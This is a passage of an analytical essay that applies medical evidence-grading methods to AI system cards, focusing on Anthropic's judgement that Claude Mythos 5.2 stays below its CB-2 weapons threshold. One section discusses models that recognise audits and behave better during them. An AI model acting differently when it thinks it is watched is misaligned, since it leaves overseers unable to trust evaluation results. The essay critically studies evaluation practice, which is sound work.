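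The tests must also be independent. Suppose a developer writes 20 scenarios and rewords each one 50 times, making 1,000 tests. If the correlation between versions of the same scenario is 0.5, the 50 versions provide about as much information as two independent tests, and the full set provides about as much as 39. The upper limit is then between 7% and 8% instead of 0.3%.

A reviewer can add up clean results from several teams if they tested the same model for the same kind of failure. Three independent teams with 100 clean tests each would lower the limit to 1%. Comparing two models is harder. If neither fails, there is no odds ratio to calculate. Deeks and colleagues explain that reviewers normally leave such studies out because they don't show which group has the higher risk. If only one model fails, software often adds half a failure to each cell of the table to avoid dividing by zero,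 which usually pulls the result towards no difference.

All these limits apply only to situations like the ones tested. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, even a large number of clean results is weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during automated audits and having a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means recognising the test appears to have shaped a real choice. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from this method. According to cheema, it was up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

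Suppose Mythos 5.2 had passed 1,000 such audits without a failure. Leaving out the 43% would leave 570 and raise the limit from 0.3% to about 0.5%. The new limit is valid only if recognition had no effect in the remaining audits and those audits resemble ordinary use. The method could have missed some recognition, and the audits that look most like tests may also be those that most tempt the model to misbehave. If the model behaved well only because it recognised tests, the remaining audits could show how it behaves otherwise only if it had failed to recognise some of them as tests.

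The 43% doesn't show that the model behaved better in those transcripts, either. Anthropic wants its models to behave the same whether or not they think someone is testing them, and recognition may have changed choices unrelated to safety. The company could help reviewers by publishing separate failure rates for transcripts with and without signs of recognition. Monitoring real use is another check, though it counts only the failures it catches.

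Other safety claims are judgements drawn from several kinds of evidence. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The change may be sensible, but a rating of "low" has no standard error, and a reviewer can't average it with a benchmark score or an outsider's "moderate".

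### Grading the evidence instead

Advocates of systematic reviews can reply that reviewers don't have to pool results. In a narrative synthesis, reviewers group the studies by question, compare the results in words and explain the differences. They can include studies that use different measures, and consider a judgement about risk alongside a benchmark score. This method suits a system card much better than a weighted average does.

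It also leaves reviewers more freedom to favour the studies they like, so they should decide in advance how to group and compare the studies. Reviewers can also repeat statistical mistakes in words. If they write that "18 of 20 tests found no danger", readers may assume the tests are independent, although all 20 may provide only as much evidence as two independent tests.

GRADE, medicine's procedure for rating certainty, makes these judgements more explicit. Reviewers rate the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious weakness, and occasionally raise it, for example if an effect is very large. GRADE has five reasons for lowering a rating, and most of the problems with pooling AI results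 fit under one of them.

| Reason to lower certainty | Example in evidence about AI |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The developer chose the settings and doesn't report them |
| Inconsistency | Two teams get very different scores, and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | Testers used an early snapshot, or the model recognised the test |
| Imprecision | There are few tests, or many tests that share their errors |
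| Publication bias | Nobody knows which other tests the developer ran |

GRADE has no agreed starting level for benchmarks. Observational studies start at low mainly because they lack random allocation. Benchmarks need random allocation less, so there is a case for starting them at high and subtracting for the weaknesses in the table. If reviewers started at low, a single serious weakness would lower the rating to very low, and nearly all developer-run tests would get that same rating.

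Even if they started with a high rating, many safety claims would probably end up rated low or very low, and two reviewers could disagree about how much to subtract. GRADE also doesn't supply the missing tests or an outside comparison. But reviewers must give a reason for each reduction, so readers can see what evidence would raise the rating. For instance, if reviewers marked a result down because the developer tested an early snapshot, someone could repeat the test on the released model.

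## One safety claim appraised by each method

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with developing new chemical or biological weapons. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of either kind. Anthropic had already treated the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1, so only CB-2 was in doubt.

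Anthropic had found this judgement difficult for months. In June it reached the same verdict about Mythos 5 but called it "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

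### What Anthropic tested

Much of the evidence that Mowshowitz quotes from the system card comes from a 16-hour exercise in which teams worked on a scientific problem with the model's help and graders scored their reports. The exercise had two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals, with 16 participants in each.

| Finding | What it suggests | Weakness |
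|---|---|---|
| No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | The model is below CB-2 | Nobody has said which score would cross it |
| A team of specialists wrote the highest-rated report | Expertise still matters | This is a single report |
| Mythos 5.2 made subtle but pervasive errors of judgement | The model is below CB-2 | The finding is a description, with no number |
| Graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | The model's help is growing | The graders were estimating |
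| 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model | The help is large | The participants were guessing too |
| Teams had significant trouble with the software and tools | The model could do better than it did | Nobody knows how much better |

The specialists' success is weak evidence, because if half the teams had included specialists, one of those teams would have written the best report half the time by chance.

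The time estimates are more worrying. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made the teams seven or eight times as fast. But the graders considered the resulting reports largely unworkable, which fits Anthropic's view that the model is good at searching the literature and running analyses but bad at judging which ideas are new or important.

The problems with tools matter most for the verdict. Anthropic says they were not necessarily due to the model's abilities. If so, the exercise may have understated what the model can do.

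Mowshowitz lists outside testing of Mythos 5.2 by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute under the headings on automated research and alignment, but he mentions none in his discussion of biology. Outsiders would also find the biology results hard to check, since most can test only the more restricted Fable 5.2.

### A randomised trial of AI help for novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, the kind of study that medicine's appraisal tools were designed for. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of biology tasks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet only or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main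 outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks within eight weeks.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

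Other results favoured AI. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.059), even in a one-sided test for improvement, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also combined all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. This analysis suggested that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The lack of a significant difference in the main result therefore doesn't show that AI doesn't help novices.

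The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, and Sentinel Bio, which supports work on biosecurity. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders about the trial's design but gave them no authority over its design or conduct. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The board had good reason to check for dangerous details, but Hong and colleagues don't say whether the funders' representatives voted on publication or could have stopped it.

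Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began, and registered the statistical plan later, before they knew who had been in which group. They also changed some of the criteria, including the pass mark for one core task, which they lowered to a fifth of its original level after the trial had ended. They disclosed this change and made it before they knew the groups, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

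### Why the trial can't settle a claim about Mythos 5.2

The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived four days before the trial ended, and Mythos 5.2 came out more than a year later, so a finding that the 2025 models gave little help is weak evidence about their successors. Also, the participants were novices, whereas CB-2 is about replacing world-leading specialists. The trial is more relevant to CB-1, but even there it can't contradict Anthropic's view that recent models have reached that threshold.

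People may also have become better at using AI since the study. Participants had four hours of training, 40% of those with AI never showed it an image of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

But the trial helps a reviewer judge how much to trust the people in Anthropic's exercise. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They were wrong about the level of success and probably about the benefit of AI. Participants' opinions were unreliable too. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

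Anthropic's graders and participants also had to guess how the work would have gone without Mythos 5.2. The trial gives no reason to assume that their guesses were right, although its own participants were novices using much weaker models. If the graders and participants also overestimated the model's help, the figures of 15 working days and 27 of 32 are too high, which would support Anthropic's verdict. Anthropic could check by giving some teams the same problem without the model.

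### The five methods applied to both

The table shows how a reviewer would probably rate the two pieces of evidence.

| Method | Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 | Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|
| Funding item | High risk, because the developer paid for the tests | High risk under the for-profit rule, because an industry body was a funder |
| Method domains | "No information" on many questions, with known problems in measurement | Low risk or some concerns under each heading |
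| Developer control | Notable concern at every stage | Little concern about design and conduct, unclear for publication |
| Statistical adjustment | No pass mark to compare an adjusted score with | Risk ratio moves from 0.79 to about 0.87, and the interval barely changes |
| Registration | A public threshold, but apparently no public plan for the tests | Registered before the start, with later changes disclosed |

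The funding item puts both in the same class, which seems too crude. Two representatives on an advisory board have much less influence than a company that designs the tests, interprets them and sells the model. A reviewer would learn more by considering the direction of the bias. The Forum's members might welcome a finding that AI gives novices little help, while a biosecurity funder might have more use for a finding of danger, so the two interests could partly offset each other. Anthropic's interests are also mixed, since it markets Mythos as its most capable class of model for biology research.

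Reviewers who judge methods would clearly separate the two. In the trial, an independent statistician assigned the groups, and the staff who measured the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Twelve people in the internet group and 13 in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions, and all counted as failures, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the result. Participants unavoidably knew whether they had AI, but the outcomes came from laboratory measurements. The trial's main weakness is imprecision, which RoB 2 doesn't rate.

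A reviewer can't use RoB 2 to rate Anthropic's verdict as a whole, but could use it to rate the feasibility scores. The reviewer would have doubts about how those scores were measured, because the tools were faulty and the grading was subjective.

The methods differ most on whether a correction would matter. A reviewer might think the trial understated AI's help by about 10%, give or take 20%. The published interval implies a standard error of 0.61 for the logarithm of the risk ratio, and allowing for the bias raises it only to 0.64. The new interval is 0.25 to 3.1, much like the old one, because most of the uncertainty comes from chance. A larger trial would reduce the uncertainty far more than a better estimate of the funders' influence.

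For Mythos 5.2, the uncertainty is mostly about bias, and the reviewer can't say how much bias would change the verdict. If a feasibility score of 5 would have crossed the threshold, poor tools would need to have lowered the score by only 2 points, but if it took an 8, they would need to have lowered it by 5, which is harder to believe. A registered plan could have set the threshold score before the exercise began.

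None of the five methods shows that Anthropic's verdict is wrong, and none justifies much confidence in it. Under GRADE, a reviewer could mark the evidence down for risk of bias and imprecision, and also for indirectness if the two scenarios are only proxies for work on weapons. The verdict would then have low or very low certainty, although it might still be the best reading of the evidence.

### What the published record leaves open

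In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), a critique of the previous card, outside reviewers agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2, but noted that the decision depended heavily on subjective judgements by a few experts. The reviewers had to guess how many experts were involved. They thought there might have been fewer than ten, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

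The reviewers also suspected that one automated test of biological design had not drawn out the model's full ability. Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50, while the people it was compared with had two to three hours of a specialist's time. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources. Money is a crude way to compare the two sets of resources, and a bigger budget might not have raised the model's score. Anthropic could settle this by publishing scores at several budgets, as the reviewers asked.

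Anthropic's advertising gives some reason to ask whether the company tries harder when a high score would help sales. The product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports a protein-design score of 85.1%, labelled "24 hr", which presumably means that the model had a day to work. Scores on that page generally use the highest effort setting. This isn't proof, because the tasks and model versions differ.

Other questions need access to Anthropic's records. Readers can't tell whether the company ran biology tests that it left out, or how the scores would have changed if the tools had worked. To tell whether the updated threshold made this verdict easier or harder to reach, they would need to compare the old and new wording against the same results. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had apparently not asked any third party to check its conclusion on these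 weapons, although outsiders had tested the model in other areas. The reviewers suggested that an assessor see all the non-public evidence and ask follow-up questions, as SecureBio had done for one of the company's risk reports.

Such access can matter, because a verdict may depend on facts that no outsider knows. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company disclosed an 11-month gap in its filters and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The gap was a failure of safeguards and is not evidence of how much Mythos 5.2 knows. But however carefully readers in February rated the published evidence, they could not have found the gap.

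### Agreement with the verdict, and doubts about the method

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 because its results were only modestly better than those of earlier models, so it was unlikely to have crossed the line. He doesn't simply defer to Anthropic, since he rejected its verdict on automated AI research in the same card. But he based his agreement on the company's evidence and added no new measurement. The same applies to the reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also examined documents without testing the models, and aimed to assess how transparent and verifiable the June card was.

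Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way round the models' characteristic failures, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He trusted the verdict largely because the change from the last model was small, and that reasoning won't hold if the next change is large. Someone might also find the way round after the tests, for example by combining a model with other software in a better way. Even a registered, well-run and fully independent test would miss that, because it could only measure what the testers knew how to draw out at the time.

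Anthropic already takes some precautions below the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company introduced protective measures for both kinds of weapon with Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only CB-1. The post proposes keeping the main thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the obstacles to making a weapon. A developer would then have to say in advance which results short of CB-2 should worry it. That would give reviewers some of the pass marks they lack now, but little warning if a single new model passed several levels at once.
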